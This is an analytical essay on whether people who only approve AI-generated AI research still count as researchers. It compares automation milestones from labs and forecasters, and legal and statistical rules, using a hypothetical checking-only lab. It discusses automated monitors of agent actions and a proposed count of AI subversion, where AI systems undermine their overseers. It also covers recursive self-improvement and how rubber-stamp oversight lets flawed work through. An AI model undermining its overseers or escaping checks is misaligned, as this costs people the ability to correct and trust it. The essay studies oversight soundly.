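# Do people who only check AI-produced research still count as research labor?

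## What it means to only check AI research

AI research, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but AI systems now do a growing share. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that its staff merged in May 2026, while engineers mostly directed and reviewed. If the trend continues, some researchers will only examine what AI systems produce and accept or reject it. Such a person is a checker, or verifier. People disagree about whether checkers still do research, and whether a lab full of them has automated its research depends on the answer.

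### The work and its steps

A research project has roughly six steps. Somebody picks a question, designs an experiment that could answer it, writes the code, runs the experiment (often by training a small model), analyses the numbers, and accepts or rejects the result. Accepting a result means deciding it is solid enough for others to build on.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate the computing budget. Research engineers write the code, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, breaks the work into over sixty tasks, including watching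 training runs in progress and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI made the list because the standard US database of occupations describes this kind of job too vaguely to show which parts AI has taken over.

Toner and colleagues also cite a small study of AI researchers and engineers that sorted their work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The study doesn't list acceptance, or deciding whether to believe the results, as a separate category. That makes sense for human research, where whoever ran the experiment and analysed the numbers usually made that decision first. Acceptance becomes a separate job only when AI systems do everything that comes before it.

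### Why people forecast automation

An automation milestone is a defined point, such as "full automation of AI research", that people predict will arrive or declare has arrived. Toner and colleagues describe full automation as the stage when AI systems drive the entire research process. OpenAI aims to build what it calls a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

The interest comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems take over a small part of research and speed it up by, say, 20%. The faster research yields better systems, which take over a larger part, and the speedup grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off such an "intelligence explosion". Participants in the Georgetown workshop broadly agreed that this scenario is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is. Some expected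 diminishing returns to research to end the loop. Others expected the steps that AI cannot do to slow the rest, or progress to keep requiring new kinds of human contribution. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two further obstacles, a fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the months it can take to train each new model. It concludes that plausible workarounds exist, partly because better algorithms have in the past made both experiments and training more efficient.

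METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, working largely as a research assistant under people who remained in control. Outsiders cannot fully check that attribution because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

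Toner and colleagues expect a heavily automated lab to produce fewer outputs that people can follow and to leave less time for reviewing them, because competition pushes companies to move fast. Checking would therefore get harder around the time it becomes the only job left for people.

### Five roles behind "human in the loop"

People in the industry often call the work left to staff "human in the loop", a phrase that can mean at least five different activities. Suppose an AI agent (an AI system that works through a long task on its own) reports that a change to the training recipe gives the same model quality with 5% less computing power. A member of staff might have done any of the following.

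1. Set the direction: told the agents to look for savings in training cost rather than, say, better safety tests, and given them a budget.
2. Reproduced the result: rerun the old and new recipes from the agent's code and data, and compared the numbers.
3. Criticised it: looked for faults (perhaps the agent tuned the new recipe carefully and left the old one untuned) and sent back objections.
4. Approved it after reading: gone through the report, found it convincing and accepted it.
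5. Signed without reading.

People who set the direction of research are clearly doing research work. Choosing the question is a step of research on every list above, and Toner and colleagues rank direction-setting and prioritisation as the highest research skills, arguing that full automation can come only after AI can do them. An Anthropic project from April 2026 shows how much can depend on direction-setting. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and measured success as the share of the gap they closed between a known floor and a known ceiling. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic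 calls direction-setting the only meaningful role a human played, but the people who wrote the rubric also did a checker's work in advance, because the score determined which attempts had succeeded. Despite the agents' high score, their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

OpenAI's staff say something similar about ideas. When the company asked researchers where the central ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra came from, those who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every one to people. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the answer had shifted slightly by GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when pre-training researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People may give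 themselves too much credit, and one of the researchers had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last. For now, though, people still come up with ideas, and nobody seriously denies that this is research.

The dispute concerns the other four roles, and the case for calling them research is not equally good.

Reproduction has the strongest claim to count as research labor, because it creates new evidence. Someone who reruns the two recipes gets a second set of numbers, which can contradict the agent's and expose mistakes that no reader would find. In a twelve-week trial in autumn 2026, nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 labs published research on the preprint site alphaXiv and reviewed one another's papers, partly by rerunning the experiments. The reruns exposed errors that did not show in the manuscripts, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за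 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Those reviewers were machines, which suggests that reproduction may not last as a human job. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can replicate a published paper's results using its code and data, Anthropic reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

A critic adds objections instead of data. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, for example, the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers reviewed agents' attempts at the same research questions and rejected both attempts. Objections can change the next version of the work, so criticism can become a way of setting its direction. "Run it again with the old recipe properly tuned" is both a criticism and an instruction to do a new experiment. To count how many of its people still do research, a lab would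 have to decide where criticism becomes direction-setting, and I doubt two labs would draw the line in the same place.

A lab that wanted to count its remaining researchers would have to decide what separates checking research from doing it, and two labs would probably decide differently.

Someone who reads AI-produced research and approves it contributes a judgement but no data or objections. That judgement may still be a large contribution. Anthropic lists "which results to trust", along with choosing which problems matter, as part of the research taste in which people keep an advantage for now. The judgement is also hard to make well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, so a reader who checks only whether a report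 looks finished will miss them.

Signing without reading is the purest form of rubber-stamping. The approval comes whether or not the work is sound, so it carries no information about the work. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes a comparison with chess, where computers now play far better than people. A human paired with a computer can still draw against another computer by deferring to the machine on every move, but she writes that the human is then "pure deadweight". On paper, the person who signs without reading looks the same as the person who read for four hours, since each leaves a name and a date.

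### A lab where people only check

A hypothetical lab has 100 staff who each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 4,000 hours. Its AI agents do all the research, from choosing the questions to designing, coding and running the experiments and analysing the results. Every week they deliver 1,000 outputs, where an output is one finished piece of research, such as the 5% saving above. Of these, 100 are flawed, meaning that the conclusion is wrong or the evidence does not support it, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The staff's only job is to accept or reject each output, and the lab builds only on what they accept.

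If they share the work evenly, each person handles ten outputs a week and has four hours for each. They may spend that time rerunning the experiment, looking for faults or reading the report, or they may sign immediately and go home. Either way, the agents get back a single word, so a critic in this lab cannot steer the next experiment through comments. This restriction is artificial and is meant to exclude direction-setting.

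No real lab works like this yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents complete on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rates in March were 23% and 13%, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents do worse on whole projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a new training technique as good as one from a human paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempts reached 15% of the paper's gain. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic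 co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

The alphaXiv trial comes closest to the made-up lab. Its agents formed their own hypotheses and produced 936 studies in twelve weeks, or 78 a week. In a blind comparison of 202 agent papers with recent human preprints, the agents' work scored higher on experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and lower on novelty (7.05 against 7.45). Both judges were AI systems, so the scores should be read with some caution. Unlike the staff of the made-up lab, people in the trial still set the general directions. They also supplied the computing power and budgets, and afterwards had to sort through the papers to find the ones that mattered.

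AI systems can also check research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that goes from idea to finished manuscript and then reviews its own paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. That is a modest bar, but someone is already trying to automate the job that the made-up lab's 100 people hold.

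### The two simple answers

One answer is that those 100 people do research by checking, because the lab accepts nothing without them. If they all stayed home, the agents would keep producing outputs, but none would get into the next model. On this view, accepting outputs is a step of research like any other, so a lab that needs 100 people for it has not fully automated research.

The opposite answer is that checkers do not count, because they produce nothing. Every question, experiment and conclusion came from the agents. Without the staff, the same 1,000 outputs would exist, with the same 100 flaws. Checkers can block an output, but that does not make them its producers, just as stopping a shipment does not make a customs officer its manufacturer.

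Neither reason distinguishes people who check carefully from people who sign without looking. The lab's rules require a signature whether the signer spent four hours rerunning an experiment or never opened the file, and in either case the signer didn't produce the output. A rule based on either reason alone will therefore give the same result for a lab that stops nearly all of its 100 flawed outputs as for a lab that lets them all through.

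Whether a lab has fully automated its research depends on whether checkers count as research labor. Suppose the last person in the lab doing hands-on research moved to checking in January 2029. If checkers don't count, the lab fully automated its research that month. If they do, it reaches the milestone only when AI also takes over accepting the research. That might never happen if company policy or the law requires a human signature, even one that adds little. Cotra observes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

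Companies and their reviewers already disagree about thresholds of this sort. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. OpenAI wants AI labs to be required to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Without an agreed way to count checkers, one lab could report 100 research workers while another with an identical workflow reported none.

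## How published milestones treat people who only check

Companies and forecasters that define automated AI research rarely say whether a person who only checks it counts as a researcher, so the answer for the 100-person lab depends on what each definition measures. Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly define it by how people take part in the work, so one person who approves results can keep a lab below the top level. The scenario *AI 2027* defines it by what the AI systems can do, regardless of what the staff do. Cotra's test is how much progress would slow if the staff left.

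The lab can run in two ways with the same agents. In one, the staff spend four hours checking each output and stop nearly all of the 100 flawed ones. In the other, they sign without opening the file, and all 1,000 outputs go through.

### Who takes part in the work

Epoch AI rates each task on its list of research work from 0 to 5, according to how far current AI systems automate it.

| Level | Name | How people and AI share the task |
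|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but the same people do the work in the same way |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
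| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement |

Human review appears as early as level 2, where people also do most of the work. By level 4 they have handed over nearly everything except supervision, correction and approval. A task reaches level 5 when people no longer do those either, so a task that AI otherwise does entirely stays at level 4 if a human still approves it.

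The staff of the made-up lab fit level 4 imperfectly. They approve outputs, but they don't watch the agents work and can't correct their course, because the agents get back only a yes or a no. Whether approval alone keeps the lab at level 4 depends on how a rater reads "little or no" in the definition of level 5. In the careful version, people spend 4,000 hours a week on approval, which is too much to call little. In the signing version, at ten seconds a signature, the whole staff spends under three hours a week, and a rater could fairly give the lab a 5. That rating seems right, but it depends only on the hours. The lab would stay at level 4 even if the staff read every report for four hours and then approved them all without catching any errors.

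The rating also changes with how finely a rater divides the work. Epoch AI tried to split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and producing research and accepting it look like two such parts. Suppose one rater scores the lab on choosing questions, designing experiments, coding, running and analysing, and treats human approval as the last stage of each. All five steps get a 4, so this rater reports that none of the lab's steps are autonomous. A second rater counts acceptance as a sixth step, gives the other five a 5, and reports that 83% of the lab's steps are autonomous. Epoch AI's six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) don't include acceptance, although deciding what to continue comes close.

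Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and asks for corrections. It also notes that AI might never take over some tasks because nobody will need them. For example, agents may not need a memo of key takeaways if they can inform one another in other ways. Approval could disappear for the same reason. A company that stopped asking for signatures would move its work from level 4 to level 5 without any improvement in its AI systems.

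Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, applies Epoch AI's scale to a whole company. Anthropic examined its internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate how much of the work AI was doing. It calls the result the Anthropic R&D Automation Index and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), 26% of the company's AI research was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still make the decisions. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

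Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) lists the company's own caveats about the ratings, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. For checkers, the choice of evidence matters at least as much. A model that reads Slack messages will find the same "approved" whether the person reran the experiment or never opened the file. On records like these, the made-up lab would score 100% at AL4 whether its people checked carefully or only signed, and it would keep that score as long as anybody signed.

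Press reports also describe AL5 more strictly than Epoch AI does. Mint describes a system that finds a problem, works out what needs doing, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. Epoch AI allows a little human involvement at level 5. If Anthropic's raters apply the stricter definition, one required signature before deployment would be enough to keep the index at 0% AL5, even if the signature had become a formality.

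At AL4 a human "supervises", but judging by other figures Anthropic released with the index, supervision can involve very little human review. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to people. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they don't replace someone who judges whether a result is sound. But a company could truthfully report that people supervise its agents even if those people see only 50 cases a week.

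Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and expects the numbers to shift if the leading labs agree to slow down together. The zero at AL5 is consistent with METR's conclusion in November that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. According to ETV Bharat, though, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that made such contributions seem close. METR also judged that a public risk report from August understated how fast the company was speeding up, and Anthropic has promised its own analysis of its pace.

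OpenAI deliberately set both of its milestones below level 5. The first, an "automated research intern", is a system that people direct and that can do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. The next, an automated AI researcher planned for March 2028, is a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

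The made-up lab is well past the first milestone, since its agents choose their own questions and need no direction. It has also passed the second, even though all 100 checkers still work there. OpenAI could therefore announce an automated AI researcher in the same month that Epoch AI's raters gave every task at the company a 4, and OpenAI and the raters would both be right by their own definitions. Someone who read "automated AI researcher" as "no human researchers" would misunderstand the announcement.

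OpenAI also leaves a checker's decisions to its staff. They set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They intervene in much of the agents' longer work too, so for now they do more than check.

In its statistics, OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. Under that rule, a checker is a researcher because of where they work, whatever they contribute. The rule affects the ratio of agent to human labor, which had reached 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor in the research organisation by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. In the made-up lab, all 100 checkers would count as human labor, and the ratio would be the same whether or not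 they read the reports.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research task, using Epoch AI's list, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. But planning may take few words, and accepting a result takes only one, so a small share of the text or the hours doesn't show that progress depends little on a task.

A 2026 paper on AutoResearch, research that AI agents carry out in a loop, defines a scale of levels, and at the middle level acceptance still depends on a human. Epoch AI's scale puts human approval one step below the top. The made-up lab could therefore be halfway up one scale and one step from the top of the other with the same people doing the same job, so readers can learn little about what the staff do from the level number alone.

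*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes things to measure, which avoids the need for a verdict. It argues that the existing data, mainly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. Its metrics include the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on equipment such as computing power rather than on people. If the made-up lab spends $950 million a year on computing and $50 million on staff, its capital share is 95%. The share is the same in the careful and signing versions, because the lab pays its staff either way.

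Researcher time allocation, another metric in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, better distinguishes the careful version from the signing version. An accurate time record would show 4,000 hours of checking a week and no design, coding or analysis for the careful version, and almost no hours at all for the signing version. Checking hours appear under their own heading, so readers can decide for themselves whether to count them as research. Hours don't show whether the checking works, though. A lab would also need records of what its checkers rejected and whether they were right, and a company that wants to look careful has some reason to report long hours of review.

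The same paper proposes counting incidents of AI subversion, in which AI systems undermine the people or controls meant to oversee them. That metric concerns another reason to have checkers, which is to keep control of the agents. A lab could decide that its checkers contribute nothing to research and still want them for safety. The definitions above mostly leave out this distinction, since they use "human approves" both for approving an output's scientific quality and for approving it as safe to run.

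### What the AI systems can do

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the "superhuman coder" a well-known milestone. This is an AI system that can do the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The group later used the "automated coder", a system able to do all of an AI project's coding and so replace its entire coding staff. Both milestones are defined by what the system can do, so a company could reach either one and still employ all its engineers because of habit, law or delays in reorganising.

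Under capability definitions, the verdict on the made-up lab is the same whether its checkers are careful or just sign off, because the agents are the same. Whether the agents count as a superhuman coder depends on how they compare with the best human coders. One in ten of the agents' outputs is flawed, so they may fall short if those coders make mistakes in their code less often than that, and may qualify if they make them more often. Some of the flawed outputs may have problems unrelated to code, such as a bad experiment.

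The automated coder is harder to judge, because a coding staff includes people who review code. A system that writes all the code but needs 20 engineers to find its mistakes has replaced the writers but not the reviewers. Read literally, the milestone requires that the project could do without its code reviewers too, which is already close to Cotra's test. The superhuman coder has no such condition, so a system that still needs reviewers could meet that milestone but not the automated coder, even though both come from the same group.

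Neither milestone covers all of research. *AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder before the automation of AI research, and its next step is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human researcher. That job includes deciding which results to believe. An AI system that produced excellent experiments but couldn't identify the 100 flawed outputs among its 1,000 would arguably not meet this definition, because a first-rate human researcher would at least doubt some of them. If careful human checkers can reliably find flaws that the agents miss, the agents don't yet have the best researchers' skills.

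The forecast *AI 2027* uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Epoch AI objects that the tests behind the measure leave out much of research, such as coordinating five projects at once or working without a clear criterion for success. The missing criterion matters most for people who only check. A test needs a way to score answers, so whoever built it has already decided what counts as acceptable, and a high score doesn't show that the AI could have made that decision.

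In one of its own tests, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. The test is good evidence that Claude can produce faster code, but the checks that decide whether a faster version is acceptable existed before Claude started. Automating the production of faster code in a task like this would not automate the writing of the checks.

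Anthropic also tested judgement. It selected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only what came before, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the human's. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. But the human had chosen badly at all of these moments. On 127 others, where the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

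The experiment shows that AI is improving at direction-setting, or choosing what to do next. Deciding whether a finished result is true is a different skill, and the experiment provides little evidence about it. The judge was another Claude, so no person checked the winner. Anthropic also used Claude as the judge for its index and for its measure of how often coding sessions succeed. If AI systems are poor judges of research, these figures could be too high or too low, and the people best placed to find out are the human checkers whose jobs are in question.

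### What happens without the staff

Cotra's removal test measures automation by how much progress would slow if the humans were gone. Anthropic hasn't proposed such a milestone, but the three futures it sketched in June 2026 also differ in roughly how much progress would depend on humans.

In the first future Anthropic describes, the trend stalls and today's AI capabilities spread through the economy. Anthropic includes it for completeness and thinks it unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people continue to set research directions and judge results. Anthropic believes the industry is probably heading there, and reports that human code review is already a bottleneck at the company. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems can design and build their own successors. People still have jobs in this future, but Anthropic expects most of their effort to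 move to "oversight, validation, and verification" of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

This third future could support either simple answer about checkers. People still verify the results, so research seems to need them. But Anthropic also writes that the pace of progress would then depend entirely on computing power, or on how quickly the AI systems find more efficient methods. If that is true, the verifiers don't affect the pace, so the lab can't be waiting for a person to accept every output. The verifiers might instead inspect a sample of results after the agents have moved on, or have the power to stop the lab in an emergency and almost never use it.

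The careful version of the made-up lab therefore doesn't belong in Anthropic's third future. Although its people only verify, its agents still wait for them. It doesn't quite fit the second future either, because the staff no longer set directions. The signing version fits the third much better. Signing takes ten seconds per output and doesn't delay the agents, which build on all 1,000 outputs, including the flawed ones. By this standard, the lab with worse checking is more fully automated, which is accurate but not a good thing.

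METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9-fold and attributed most of the speedup to AI, in effect comparing the company with a version of itself that had less help from AI. Cotra's comparison is with a version that has no people. A large effect in one comparison doesn't imply a small effect in the other, so even an exact figure for the speedup from AI wouldn't show whether the company could do without people. The made-up lab would have no research to check if it lost its agents, but losing its careful checkers would also matter, because it would start building on 100 flawed results a week. That might slow progress a great deal or only slightly.

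Epoch AI notes in a footnote that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI systems would already be giving research a substantial boost. Progress could be very fast while humans still approved each step. A regulator who used these milestones as a warning and waited for AL5 might act too late. One who acted at the first AL4 ratings would have had to act by February 2026, when under 1% of Anthropic's work was at AL4.

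### Verdicts on the example lab

| Definition | What decides it | Careful version | Signing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's level 5 | Little or no human involvement | Not reached: 4,000 hours of checking a week | Arguably reached: under three hours a week |
| AL5 in Anthropic's index, as Mint describes it | No human involvement at all | Not reached | Not reached while anyone must sign |
| AutoResearch scale | Whether acceptance depends on a human | Middle level | Middle level on paper, higher in practice |
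| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks under human direction | Reached | Reached |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Research under human supervision | Reached | Reached |
| Researcher time allocation, from Chan and colleagues | Hours by activity, with no pass mark | All hours go to checking | Almost no hours of any kind |
| Superhuman coder | Coding ability against the best human coder | Reached if the agents' code is as good | Same as the careful version |
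| Automated coder | Ability to replace the whole coding staff | Reached if the project could manage without its code reviewers | Same as the careful version |
| Full recursive self-improvement, in Anthropic's third future | AI builds its successor, and computing power and efficiency set the pace | Not reached: the agents wait for people | Reached in effect |
| Cotra's removal test | How much progress slows without the staff | Depends on the harm that 100 flawed outputs a week would do | Reached: the same outputs go through |

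## How research statistics, authorship rules and law treat people who only approve

Before AI systems did any research, statisticians, journal editors, patent offices and courts already had to classify people who only approve work. For example, a laboratory director signs off a report, a senior doctor approves a junior's paper, and a bank clerk confirms a computer's decision on a loan. The rules for these people are relevant to the 100-person lab too, though they lead to different conclusions about it.

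### Research statistics

In June 1963 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets common standards for economic statistics, met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to count research. The *Frascati Manual 2015* is the seventh edition of the resulting rulebook, which statistical offices use worldwide.

The OECD counts everyone who contributes directly to a research project and sorts them into three groups. Researchers are "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Technicians run experiments, write programs and maintain equipment, normally under a researcher's supervision. Other supporting staff include secretaries, craftsmen and an accountant who works for a single research team. Guards, canteen workers and the central finance department serve research only indirectly, so the OECD leaves them out. It also leaves out the work of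 distributing research grants, although many projects could not start without a funder's approval.

What people do on a project determines their group, regardless of their job title, degree, seniority or employer. Someone hired as a researcher who spends the year operating equipment for others counts as a technician that year.

A full-time reviewer would probably be a researcher, because the OECD lists evaluating the results of experiments among a researcher's typical tasks. It also classes managers as researchers if they plan and manage the scientific side of other researchers' work. A manager who approves only money and contracts is supporting staff at most. The OECD excludes routine testing, but that work is more like calibrating instruments and analysing soil samples. The staff of the made-up lab judge whether new claims are true, even if they put every output through the same checklist.

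The OECD also measures time in full-time equivalents (FTE), the share of a normal working year that a person spends on research. Its headcount leaves out anyone below 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year. In the careful version of the lab, all 100 people check full time, so the lab has 100 researchers. In the signing version, each person's ten signatures take 100 seconds a week, below the threshold of four hours. Even one person doing all the signing would reach only 0.07 FTE, so the lab would have no researchers.

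That result looks sensible, but it depends on the lab recording its hours accurately. Where records of actual research time are missing, the OECD allows an estimate from contracted hours alone, which would count the same signers as 100 full-time researchers. A lab could also lower the count by buying its checking from an agency. If the lab doesn't choose the individuals who do the work, the OECD counts the cost as research spending but doesn't count the people.

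Counting zero researchers at the signing lab would also conflict with the OECD's reasoning that every organisation performing research has at least one researcher, since researchers generally lead the projects. A statistician would have to call one of the signers a researcher or conclude that a lab producing 1,000 results a week does no research, because these statistics do not allow for fully automated research.

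### Authorship

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has four criteria for authors of scientific papers. The AMWA's *ICMJE Authorship Guidelines and Acknowledging Non-author Contributions*, from the association of American medical writers, gives them in full. An author must have done all of the following:

1. made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
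2. drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approved the final version;
4. agreed to be accountable for the whole work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Authors must therefore approve the paper, but a person who does nothing else gets only an acknowledgement. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, everyone who meets the first criterion should have the chance to help with reviewing, drafting and approving. The authors decide among themselves who qualifies, and journal editors don't arbitrate.

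In the made-up lab, someone who reruns an agent's experiment acquires data and so meets the first criterion. Someone who only reads the report has a weaker claim that depends on whether judging the agent's conclusion counts as interpreting the data. Both could say they reviewed the work critically, but the lab lets them answer only yes or no, so their review doesn't change the paper's text. Someone who signs without reading has approved the paper and can promise to be accountable for it, but doesn't meet the first two criteria.

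Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* describes a new section on AI, under which AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. A paper from the signing lab would therefore have no legitimate author. A paper from the careful lab might have one, the person who reran the experiment and would answer for the result, even though that person didn't design the study or write the paper.

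### Patents

US patent law defines an inventor by "conception", which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention as it will work in practice. Under the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) applies the same test whether or not the inventor used AI. This guidance replaced a February 2024 version that had used the *Pannu* factors, a test for joint inventors based on how significant each person's contribution was. The USPTO now uses those factors only to compare people with one another. It classes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, so a person working alone with AI has no co-inventor to be compared with. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the change a significant policy shift with major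 implications for research teams.

Conception requires a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan. Someone who told the agents to look for savings in training cost would therefore not be the inventor of the recipe the agents found, even though setting the direction is plainly research.

The careful checker is a harder case. After four hours with the report, a checker may be able to describe the new recipe completely. The USPTO asks whether a person knew every element of the invention so clearly that only ordinary skill was needed to build it, and it accepts that inventors may use other people's ideas. The lab's lawyers could therefore argue that the checker conceived the recipe with the help of a tool.

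The problem with this argument is that the checker received the idea already complete. The law firm Sterne Kessler reads the rule as requiring a natural person who *formed* the idea. Similarly, the rule for plant patents requires an inventor to have helped create the new variety, as well as recognising that it is unique and reproducing it. The USPTO also applies that rule to plants developed with AI. The rule comes from a separate part of the patent statute, so it is only an analogy for training recipes, but it is the clearest case of the law refusing a patent to someone who only recognised a good result.

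On that reading, neither version of the lab could properly patent what its agents invent, because neither has a human inventor. In practice the lab might get away with naming a checker as the inventor, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people listed on an application are the true inventors.

### Data protection

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to, and they come with safeguards such as the right to have a human step in.

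EU data protection regulators don't let a company avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by telling an employee to always approve what the computer decides about customers. If someone routinely applies the computer's results without any actual influence on them, the regulators still consider the decision solely automated. The overseer must have the authority and competence to change it.

Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Britain's version of the rule has, since 5 February 2026, replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. But a decision still counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". In March, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance for consultation, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It lists five signs of such involvement, which can be applied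 to the lab.

| What the human should do or have | Careful version | Signing version |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Yes | No |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes | Yes, but never does |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes, by rejecting an output | Yes |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Yes, if the lab hired well | The same |
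| Take into account the relevant data and factors | Yes | No |

The signers meet three of the five signs, because people have authority and training whether or not they use them. Only the first and last signs distinguish the two versions.

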